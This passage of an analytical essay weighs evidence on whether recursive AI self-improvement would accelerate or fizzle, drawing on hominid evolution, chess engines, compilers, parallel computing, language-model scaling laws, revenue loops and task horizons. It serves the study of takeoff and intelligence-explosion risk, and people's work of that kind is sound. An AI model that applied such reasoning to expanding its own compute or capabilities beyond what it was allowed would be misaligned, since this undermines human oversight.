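Another version concerns general reasoning. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so little lies beyond that level. Yudkowsky found this less convincing, because many people try and fail to understand linear algebra. Given endless paper, an immortal person who didn't understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand it.

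He was willing to believe that hominids had crossed some large thresholds, but not that they had crossed all of them. Humans cannot rewrite their own source code or expand onto new hardware, for instance, and either ability might be another threshold. This answers the claim that no large gains remain. But if hominids did cross thresholds, the chimpanzee comparison is a weaker measure of returns, because a gain from crossing a threshold is not good evidence of how much the next ordinary improvement will bring.

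### Why only successful planets have observers

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy to evolve. Even if it appeared on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about its difficulty would be living on such a planet.

The timing of events on Earth is more informative. Yudkowsky relied on a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and on an earlier result of Hanson's about "hard steps", steps that would usually take longer than the whole time available. Suppose lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to pick and lock B anywhere from 0 to 20, with all times in each range equally likely. Most burglars fail to open both within two hours. Among the few who succeed, every combination of times that fits within two hours is equally likely, so each lock takes 40 minutes on average, even though A normally takes ten times as long.

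Hard steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history, however improbable each was. Five such steps in four billion years would usually be hundreds of millions of years apart. The chance that any particular step took five million years or less, the time from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans, is about 0.6 per cent. The chance that it took 50 million years or less, roughly the time since human ancestors were comparable to mice, is about 6 per cent. A hard step is more plausible earlier, at the origin of life or of complex cells.

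If the hard-step model is right, observer selection therefore does little to weaken the evidence from hominids. It does mean that AI could meet an unexpected obstacle at an early stage. Yudkowsky thought that such an obstacle would probably cause many different AI systems to get stuck at about the same point, below the level of a mouse, but he put little weight on this prediction. Engineers may also find it easy to take steps that were hard for evolution.

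### From natural selection to engineering

Yudkowsky concluded that any level of intelligence should be easier for engineers to reach than it was for natural selection, although natural selection has a very long head start. An engineer can imagine a finished wheel before building it. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and half a wheel is useless, so rotating wheels are very rare in living things even though they are efficient. Engineers also don't have to wait hundreds of generations for an improvement to spread. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to catch on, with a 4 per cent chance of catching on at all.

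That conclusion limits the total effort engineers would need, but k depends on how the effort changes from one step to the next. Suppose it took natural selection 1,000 units of effort to reach *Homo erectus* and 10 more to reach modern humans. Engineers might need 8 units for the first part and 9 for the second. They would have used less effort than natural selection at both points, but the second part would have been harder than the first for them and easier for natural selection.

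Yudkowsky considered a similar case, in which engineers take eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans. He said this was possible but would astonish him. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have done nearly all the work. He allowed one exception, that engineers might match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain, as they had already done with human performance at chess.

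AI has since developed more like the exception. Language models can write software and prove theorems, although nobody first built a machine with all the abilities of a mouse or a *Homo erectus*. They do not match any single point on the evolutionary path, so it is hard to say which part of natural selection's difficulty curve should apply to them.

### What natural selection was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the chimpanzee comparison in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his point that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. On this view, chimpanzees are bad at these things because being good at them would have been little use to an individual chimpanzee, and human ability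 shot up when selection happened to favour something related. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find useful abilities early and improve them gradually.

The objection undermines using the gap between chimpanzees and humans to estimate what a small improvement in design can achieve, because a large gain from the first attention to a neglected ability is a poor guide to the gain from more attention. It does not affect the calculation about mutations or the growth of the brain.

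Some of the evidence from human evolution holds even if Christiano's argument is right. A modest number of genetic changes turned an ape into an animal that can build nuclear reactors, although no ancestor ever benefited from building one. So designs with very broad abilities can be close to designs without them. Christiano's argument is about how many useful but weaker systems developers would build before they reached such a design.

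Ngo split the argument into two premises. He put roughly 50 per cent on the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and roughly 30 per cent on the claim that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that makes their systems much more useful. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 15 per cent. A commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that after so many layers of argument he was no longer confident that he was discussing the right question.

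The first premise depends on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo gave a 40 per cent probability to the explanation that culture is of little use until a species has other skills. In support, he cited experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one individual to the next. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. So a smooth improvement in copying can produce a sudden improvement in culture. Another commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly.

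Ngo gave 45 per cent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but selection on individuals did not favour it. For example, a new word helps nobody until someone else understands it, and a listener has to trust the speaker. Ngo gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and need other abilities to evolve first.

Ngo was more sceptical of the second premise. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If a simple idea goes unnoticed while computing power keeps growing, its discovery could bring a larger jump than it would have earlier. Developers also rely on training methods they do not fully understand, and may be unable to specify the abilities they want.

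Rohin Shah, replying in the comments, thought this missed the point. Someone who has studied physics for years may then learn abstract algebra very quickly, but their earlier lack of progress in algebra was not an oversight, because algebra was not their goal. Likewise, Shah thought the key fact about AI was that people select systems for usefulness, even if they do it clumsily. Ngo proposed a test in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization and sees whether the monkeys advance more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards no and Shah towards yes, but the experiment would take far too long to run.

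A later reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), addresses the argument that evolution created a much faster process, human learning, and that AI training may suddenly do the same. Pope answers that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so nearly all learning within lifetimes was lost until culture let humans keep some of it. AI developers can save and copy a trained model, so they do not start with the same loss. If Pope is right, much of the human jump came from reducing a loss of learning that AI never had, and the jump is a poor basis for estimating k.

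## Search, chess and parallel computing as evidence about returns (2013 and the replies)

Computers allow a more direct test of returns than fossils do, because anyone can give a program more computing power and measure how much it improves. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to consider. Programs can ignore most of these positions, but by one estimate they still need six times the speed to search one level deeper. The work grows in a similar way for many other problems. The strongest computing argument for a k below one is that, because of this growth, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested.

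### When logarithmic returns lead to a fizzle

In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, an AI with 1,000 units of work gains about 6.9 units of performance, and reinvesting them raises the next gain by only 0.007, so k is about 0.001.

This result assumes that one unit of performance is worth one unit of work, so an AI with 1,000 units of work barely benefits from seven more. But an improvement could make all of the AI's work more effective. Suppose each unit of performance multiplies its work by m. Performance is the natural logarithm of work, so a first gain of 1, perhaps supplied by human researchers, raises performance by a further ln m. That second gain leads to a third of (ln m)². Each gain is ln m times the one before, so k = ln m.

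| m | k | Total gain in performance | Total increase in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 11.9 | 57,000-fold |
| 3 | 1.10 | no limit | no limit |

Logarithmic returns lead to a fizzle only when m is below e, or about 2.718. The threshold is e because each unit of performance requires an e-fold increase in work. If a unit required a doubling of work, the threshold would be 2. In general, to avoid a fizzle, each unit of performance has to multiply work by at least the factor required to gain that unit. Even below the threshold the effect can be large, as the 57,000-fold increase at an m of 2.5 shows.

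A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar argument with a different equation. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly T log(T) after time T, barely faster than linear growth. If the rate equals the natural logarithm of intelligence, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 137 units of time, and the next doubling takes 251.

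Growth never stops in this model, because the machine keeps finding improvements as long as it works. The equation also assumes that each improvement adds a fixed amount to intelligence. If each one multiplied intelligence by a fixed factor, the same logarithm would produce growth faster than exponential. The post claims only that diminishing returns are possible, and that this casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably".

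### Chess ratings and computing power

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 per cent against the opponent, and one with a 200-point lead about 76 per cent. Yudkowsky used chess as an example of logarithmic returns, because the same program's rating seemed to rise steadily as its computing power grew exponentially.

The measurements mostly agree, although returns fall further at high levels. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) describes an experiment from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson made versions of his chess program Belle play each other at different speeds. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Each level required six times the speed, so the gain was about 77 points per doubling of speed. Extra levels added less above 2,000, which was roughly the rating of the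 best programs in 1980.

In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average rating rose by 120 points. Grace attributes at most 30 of those points to the faster processors, although chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points per doubling of speed. Programs for the board game Go gained about 100 points per doubling, but gained less as they got stronger.

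*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. Designers in these fields had paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved, and got more capable systems in return. The paper warns that such improvements are becoming hard to afford as Moore's law breaks down.

None of these measurements gives a value for m. A chess program that gains 77 points doesn't get better at writing chess programs, so for that program m is one and k is zero. People wrote the better programs and built the faster chips. A system that does AI research could have a much higher m with the same logarithmic return on computing power.

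The value of k also depends on the units used to measure improvement. Grace suggests that the best units of output for predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate are probably those used for the input.

### Deep Blue against Rybka

Better algorithms can raise performance without any extra hardware. Yudkowsky's example compared IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. He put Deep Blue's rating at about 2,700 and its speed at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary Intel processor, whose speed he put at 2.4 billion. At face value, Rybka was about 500 points stronger on a fifth of the computing power.

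Both hardware figures are misleading. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's arithmetic speed as 11.38 billion operations per second, but this figure evidently leaves out the special chips that did most of the chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) counts 480 of these chips and estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chip did for a single position. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, according to IBM and slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. It therefore did the equivalent of up to 8 trillion instructions per second.

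Yudkowsky's figure for Rybka seems to be the processor's clock speed, which Grace gives as 2.4 GHz. The processor has four cores, so at one instruction per core per cycle it would carry out 9.6 billion instructions per second. Even if it carried out ten times as many, Deep Blue would have had about eighty times its computing power, compared with five times in Yudkowsky's version.

The corrected figures therefore strengthen his point, though the ratio is uncertain. Hsu's 40,000 is an upper limit, and a different program might not need all those calculations. The ratings are also hard to compare because Rybka's came from 1,251 games in a pool of computer players that Deep Blue never joined.

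Yudkowsky similarly compared Kasparov with Deep Blue, giving their speeds as about two and two billion moves per second. The correct figure for Deep Blue is 200 million, still a hundred million times Kasparov's. Kasparov stayed competitive because he recognized promising moves without searching through all the others. Logarithmic returns on search therefore don't place a comparable limit on what better ways of choosing moves can achieve.

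### How much progress came from algorithms

Grace collected figures from six areas of computing, counting chess and Go as one, and found that algorithmic improvements had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware.

| Area | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (a logic problem) | 5–15% a year in recent contests | Hardware fixed within a contest |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half |
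| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (planning problems) | Some programs doubled in speed each year | Left out, since the tests used modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Smaller and smaller gains in accuracy | No overall estimate |

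Some of these cases probably improved more than average. People had drawn attention to the physics simulations and the planning programs because they had improved so much, and Grace advised treating many such estimates as optimistic. AI Impacts, a research group that republished her findings, cautions that the findings stop in 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up by 2017.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* later compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish and found that algorithms contributed a larger share of the improvement. A good home computer became about eight times as fast at running the program in those years, but the 2013 version needed about 32 times the computing power to match the 2021 version. Giving the 2013 version eight times the power closed 30 to 50 per cent of the rating gap, depending on how the author measured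 it, which leaves 50 to 70 per cent for algorithms.

The split between hardware and algorithms also depends on which computer the programs run on. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gives a made-up example of two matches. A new program might beat an old one with 1 per cent of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the power of a new computer to compete. The apparent improvement is a hundredfold in the first match and ten-thousandfold in the second, because programmers adapt their methods to the computers they expect people to use. The contributions of hardware and algorithms are therefore not fully separate, and more computing power may raise the return on better algorithms.

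Algorithmic progress was also uneven over short periods. On equal hardware, a later version of Rybka was about 200 rating points stronger than the 2006 version, but nearly all the progress in computer chess between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump around 2008. The Swedish association changed its computers at about the same time, so its records alone cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of the new hardware.

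These figures are not enough to calculate k, because Grace had little data on how much research went into the improvements. The 50 points a year might have taken a constant number of programmers or a rapidly growing one. Researchers who later estimated r tried to include that effort.

### Serial and parallel work

An AI with more computing power could run more copies of itself, but some work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If a share s of a task is serial and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

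1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a project takes one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial work that can't be divided among workers. Ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 workers 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast. Adding another 1,000 workers raises the speed-up only to 19.8, and no number of workers can raise it above 20. Even a small serial share can therefore reduce the return on extra copies to almost zero.

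Faster thinking can help where extra copies cannot. Yudkowsky calculated that 150,000 years of nonstop conversation, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks in sequence. A 2013 processor could carry out about a hundred times as many steps in a day, though much simpler ones. He also saw limits on this advantage, because serial processing speed had hardly improved since 2004 and an early AI might run slowly even on a large share of the world's computers.

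Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment either. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close at night, so the researchers' thinking must limit their progress more than the equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments. If astronomers thought twice as fast, they might only wait longer for telescopes. An AI would have a strong incentive to build faster instruments, but building them would also take time.

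Yudkowsky's evidence on how well people work in parallel includes a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from five strong players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although the World played far better than any of its members could have alone. Yudkowsky thought AIs would have scaled better, because they could have copied the skills of their best player to all the others.

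In a later note he added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's discussion forum during the game, while his opponents had no access to his thoughts, and he considered the evidence substantially weaker for it. The World's defeat also fits the usual returns in chess, so it does not show that the team coordinated badly. At 60 points per doubling, 5,000 minds working together perfectly would gain about 740 points over one. If the typical voter was rated 1,600, the team would be rated about 2,340, still far below Kasparov.

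Computers can also lose capacity when they work in parallel, even on chess, where different lines of play are easy to examine separately. Hsu says each of Deep Blue's chips could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. At full speed, 480 chips would have examined about a billion positions per second, but the machine averaged about a fifth of that.

Yudkowsky also thought science made poor use of additional people. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that this was an impression of many fields he knew only distantly. Problems may get harder, or discoveries may have to build on one another, and either would also limit a population of AIs. He put more weight on causes particular to people, such as bureaucracy, years of schooling and the inability to copy a skilled mind. If he is right, the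 return on extra AI copies would be higher than the record of human science implies, but the slowdown alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### An optimizing compiler run on itself

Programmers already have software that improves software. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine instructions and rearranges them so that the program runs faster. Since a compiler is also a program, it can optimize itself. Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to process its own source code, and the resulting version takes only 50. When the faster version processes the same code, it applies the same rules and produces an identical program, so there is no further speedup.

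Making a compiler faster does not give it new ways to optimize code, so k is zero however large the first gain was. Yudkowsky used this example to show how self-improvement could stall until an AI was able to do real computer science. Until then, human researchers would have to make the further improvements, just as they improve compilers by inventing new optimizations.

He did not know where that point lies. He suggested an upper limit: an AI equal to von Neumann that could think faster and run in parallel, because if such a system could not improve on its own design, people could not either. His median guess for the start of an explosion was well below that, but far above an improved compiler. The compiler is therefore evidence about systems that apply fixed rules, but provides little evidence about systems that can discover new ones.

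### Whether hard problems limit useful progress

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers another reason to expect low returns. Boolean satisfiability, for example, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ such choices. Most computer scientists believe that, for any method, the time needed to solve the hardest formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. If designing a better AI is as hard as this in general, greater intelligence might not be enough to sustain improvement.

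But such results concern the hardest cases, and many useful cases are easier. Grace reports that one formula took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, although faster computers may explain part of the change. A 2008 program still could not solve another formula in the same collection within the time limit. The collection was meant to show rapid progress, so the slower gains in the contests are probably more typical. Even so, practical methods improved greatly on a problem that remains hard in the worst case.

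Many tasks also do not need an exact answer. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, yet programs beat every human player. An AI designing its successor likewise needs only a design better than its own, not the best possible one. A proof of worst-case difficulty therefore cannot by itself show that k is below one. Returns may still be low, because useful approximations can also get harder to improve.

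Chip design is also a search through an enormous number of possibilities, and Yudkowsky used it as a counterexample to logarithmic returns. Intel's investment in each generation of processors grew exponentially, but the number of transistor operations per second doubled in less time than the investment did. A chess program running on those processors gained only a few dozen rating points from each doubling of speed. Whether an AI would get returns like the chip maker's or the chess program's depends on how much each improvement speeds up the research behind the next one.

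## Scaling laws as evidence about returns (2020–2026)

In his 2022 post *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, Millidge proposed replacing the evidence from fossils and chess programs with evidence from neural networks. He suggested three sources: scaling laws, experiments in which language models train on their own output, and attempts to automate the design of learning algorithms. He knew of no work on how the gains from self-training changed from one round to the next, and of no automatically designed method in widespread use. Scaling laws already had plenty of data, and he took them to imply that k is below one.

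### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of computing power, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For computing power C, spent as efficiently as possible, they found that loss is proportional to

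C^(−0.05).

The relation held over a hundred-million-fold range of C. Doubling C lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much C. The team saw no flattening at the top of this range, but noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and gave the curve a floor. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, their fit was

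L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The 1.69 is an estimate of how inherently unpredictable text is, so no model could achieve a lower loss. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of computing power.

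The 2022 fit contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula did not describe them well. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents are 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data, with a floor of 1.82.

The 2020 and 2022 laws look more different than they are, mainly because only the 2022 law subtracts a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports an exponent near 0.05 in almost every study that fits a curve without a floor. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares the two laws directly and reports that their slopes are similar between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² arithmetic operations but diverge strongly outside that range. Training Chinchilla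 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so the slopes already diverged at the scale of the largest models of 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

### Closing the loop

Millidge argued that k is below one because all these laws are strongly sublinear, meaning that equal gains in performance take ever more computing power. Like the logarithmic returns in chess, the laws cover only half of the loop, because they leave out what a better model contributes to the next one. Millidge named this as his main uncertainty, asking how far a lower loss gives a system access to more computing power.

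Suppose that access rises as L^(−η), so that a 1 per cent fall in loss brings roughly η per cent more computing power. Now give the system x times as much as it had. Its loss changes by a factor of x^(−0.05), and its access to computing power then rises by a factor of x^(0.05η). On a logarithmic scale each gain is 0.05η times the one before, which gives

k = 0.05η.

For k to exceed one, η must exceed 20. At that value, an 11 per cent fall in loss would have to increase computing power tenfold. The table shows the effect of doubling a system's computing power once, with all further increases coming from the loop.

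| η | k | Total increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 15 | 0.75 | 16-fold |
| 19 | 0.95 | about a million-fold |
| 21 | 1.05 | no limit |

Millidge wrote that k is below one if access grows more slowly than a power law. This is true for large enough improvements, but even a power law leads to an explosion only if its exponent is above 20. His conclusion that k is below one therefore depends on η, which the scaling laws do not measure.

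The calculation also assumes that each level of loss gives access to a fixed amount of computing power. If a lower loss instead raised the rate at which the system acquired computing power, growth would never stop. With 0.05η equal to 0.5, for example, computing power would grow as the square of time. η would still have to exceed 20 for growth to be faster than exponential.

The 2022 fit gives a different threshold. When size and data grow in the best proportion, both terms of the reducible loss shrink as the same power of computing power, with an exponent equal to the product of the two fitted exponents divided by their sum, or about 0.154. The threshold for η is the reciprocal, 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. The corrected exponents lower it to 5.6. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computing power according to the original fit, and about 50 times according to the corrected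 one.

The thresholds of 6.5 and 20 are not directly comparable, because the first applies to reducible loss and the second to total loss. The original fit gives Chinchilla a total loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible, so a 1 per cent fall in total loss is a fall of about 8 per cent in reducible loss. An η of 6.5 for reducible loss is therefore equivalent to about 50 for total loss, or about 70 with the corrected fit. If loss has a floor, the 2020 threshold of 20 was probably too low for models of this size.

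### What the loss leaves out

Loss alone cannot determine k, because a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability. Gopher's loss is about 3 per cent higher than Chinchilla's under the original 2022 fit, and just over 1 per cent higher under the corrected fit. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher's score.

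This is possible because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. A proof of several hundred tokens may fail because of one wrong symbol, which barely affects the average. Exam scores do not measure research ability either, so the comparison does not give a value for η. But it makes a large η seem less absurd, since an 11 per cent fall in loss could mean a large change in what a model can do.

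A lower loss leads to more computing power only if the model becomes more useful, its usefulness produces money or better chips, and somebody spends the money on computing power. A system may also produce better algorithms, which let it get more from the same chips. The scaling laws don't capture this effect because they hold the algorithm roughly fixed.

### Revenue and capability

Money is the easiest of these steps to observe. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the leading AI company's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale. So far, annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The model used by the forecasters' organization, the AI Futures Project, assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing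 power adjusted for improvements in software) adds a fixed number of ECI points.

These two relations give a rough estimate of η. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds b points, revenue rises by a factor of 10^(b/15). If the company spends all its revenue on computing power at a constant price, k is b/15. In August 2026 the forecasters put the growth of the index at 15 points a year, so b depends on how fast effective compute was growing at the time. The table gives the result for several possible rates, using k = 0.05η for the last column.

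| Growth of effective compute per year | ECI points per tenfold increase | k | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 10-fold | 15 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 30-fold | 10 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 100-fold | 7.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the small exponent in the scaling law does not imply that k is far below one. This is the main reason to doubt Millidge's inference. But the estimates are weak evidence that k is near one, because revenue and capability rose over the same few years and other factors also raised revenue. Among these factors, Lifland and colleagues mention the share of computing power that companies devote to serving customers and the profit margin on that service. Customers also take time to adopt a product, so revenue might have kept rising for a while even if the models had stopped improving.

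The relation is also unlikely to last. If a company with $50 billion in revenue grew tenfold three times, its revenue would reach $50 trillion, nearly half of world output. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this to slow soon and used 5- to 7-fold as their median. Some of the leading company's revenue presumably comes from being ahead of its rivals, an advantage that disappears if they all improve together. However, AI companies can also spend investors' money, so their access to computing power may grow faster than revenue for a time.

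Even if k were above one by this route, the gains would come slowly, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because a better model has to win customers before the company can order more chips.

### Task horizons

Loss falls slowly, but some measures of what models can do have risen very fast. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's figures are 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Anthropic's models, they are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

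In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead preferred a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In March, METR issued a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend for the newest models is unknown and the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

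The contrast with loss comes largely from the choice of units. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold each year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the horizon would be rising roughly as C^0.9, while the inverse of the loss rises as C^0.05 under Kaplan's law. A loop would therefore need an η of only about 1.1 to pass the threshold if progress is measured by the horizon, compared with 20 if it is measured by loss.

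Nobody has established how much a given increase in the horizon speeds up research. If that were known, horizons would be the better scale. Lifland and colleagues thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for a leading company to prefer losing its human programmers to giving up AI for writing code. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as a function of the logarithm of effective compute. For these reasons, Lifland's group now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers.

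### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Millidge's evidence was almost entirely about pretraining. He called for scaling laws for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. DeepMind and OpenAI had both started with reinforcement learning but seemed to have dropped it in favour of language models. He took this as weak evidence that reinforcement learning scaled worse. AI companies have since combined reinforcement learning with language models, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1.

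Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question. They trained language models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, on problems they had held back. With the model and the training problems fixed, the best description was an S-shaped curve,

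R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The fitted value of B for the best method was about 2. When B is 2, the first three doublings of computing power beyond C_mid add 30, 14 and 4 per cent of the possible gain.

Returns therefore approach zero near the ceiling, and a loop that relied only on more of the same training would stall. But Khatri and colleagues could raise the ceiling. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their method. Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the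 computing power. Some ceiling is also unavoidable with this measure, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that solves every problem may still be improving, but harder problems would be needed to show it.

The S-shaped curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a training run, closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with one in which performance rises with the logarithm of computing power and has no ceiling. Both fitted the available data almost perfectly, and both gave reliable forecasts for mathematics up to about twice the computing power. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more. Most training runs end long before the S-shaped curve would level off, so the data are not yet enough to tell the two curves apart. The curves imply very different outcomes for a loop that runs through many doublings.

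Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use much more computing power to produce each answer. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Under the revenue relation above, 14 points correspond to an 8.6-fold increase in revenue and 6 points to a 2.5-fold increase. The pretraining laws of 2020 and 2022 did not predict this difference.

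A system can also use additional chips quickly by producing longer answers, because this doesn't require training a new model. But if each answer takes ten times the computing power, the same chips produce a tenth as many, so research speeds up only if one long answer is worth more than ten short ones.

### Whether k would stay steady

Because the exponents of the scaling laws hardly change over many orders of magnitude, Millidge also expected k to be roughly constant around the human level and thought a sudden increase just above it unlikely. He hoped that, if direct self-improvement scaled as steadily, researchers could measure k in small, harmless models and extrapolate to dangerous ones.

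The exponents are fairly steady, though less so than he suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the relation between computing power and the lowest achievable loss, so forecasts based on very small models differ from those based on larger ones. Even so, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. A sudden jump in the loss itself seems unlikely.

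But k is the exponent multiplied by η, so a change in η could change k even if the exponent stayed the same. Suppose η is 2 for a model that can only help programmers with small tasks, and 25 for one that can run a research project. With the exponent at 0.05 throughout, k would rise from 0.1 to 1.25. Extrapolating from models too weak to contribute to research would not predict this rise, because k is zero for all of them, however smoothly loss falls from one to the next.

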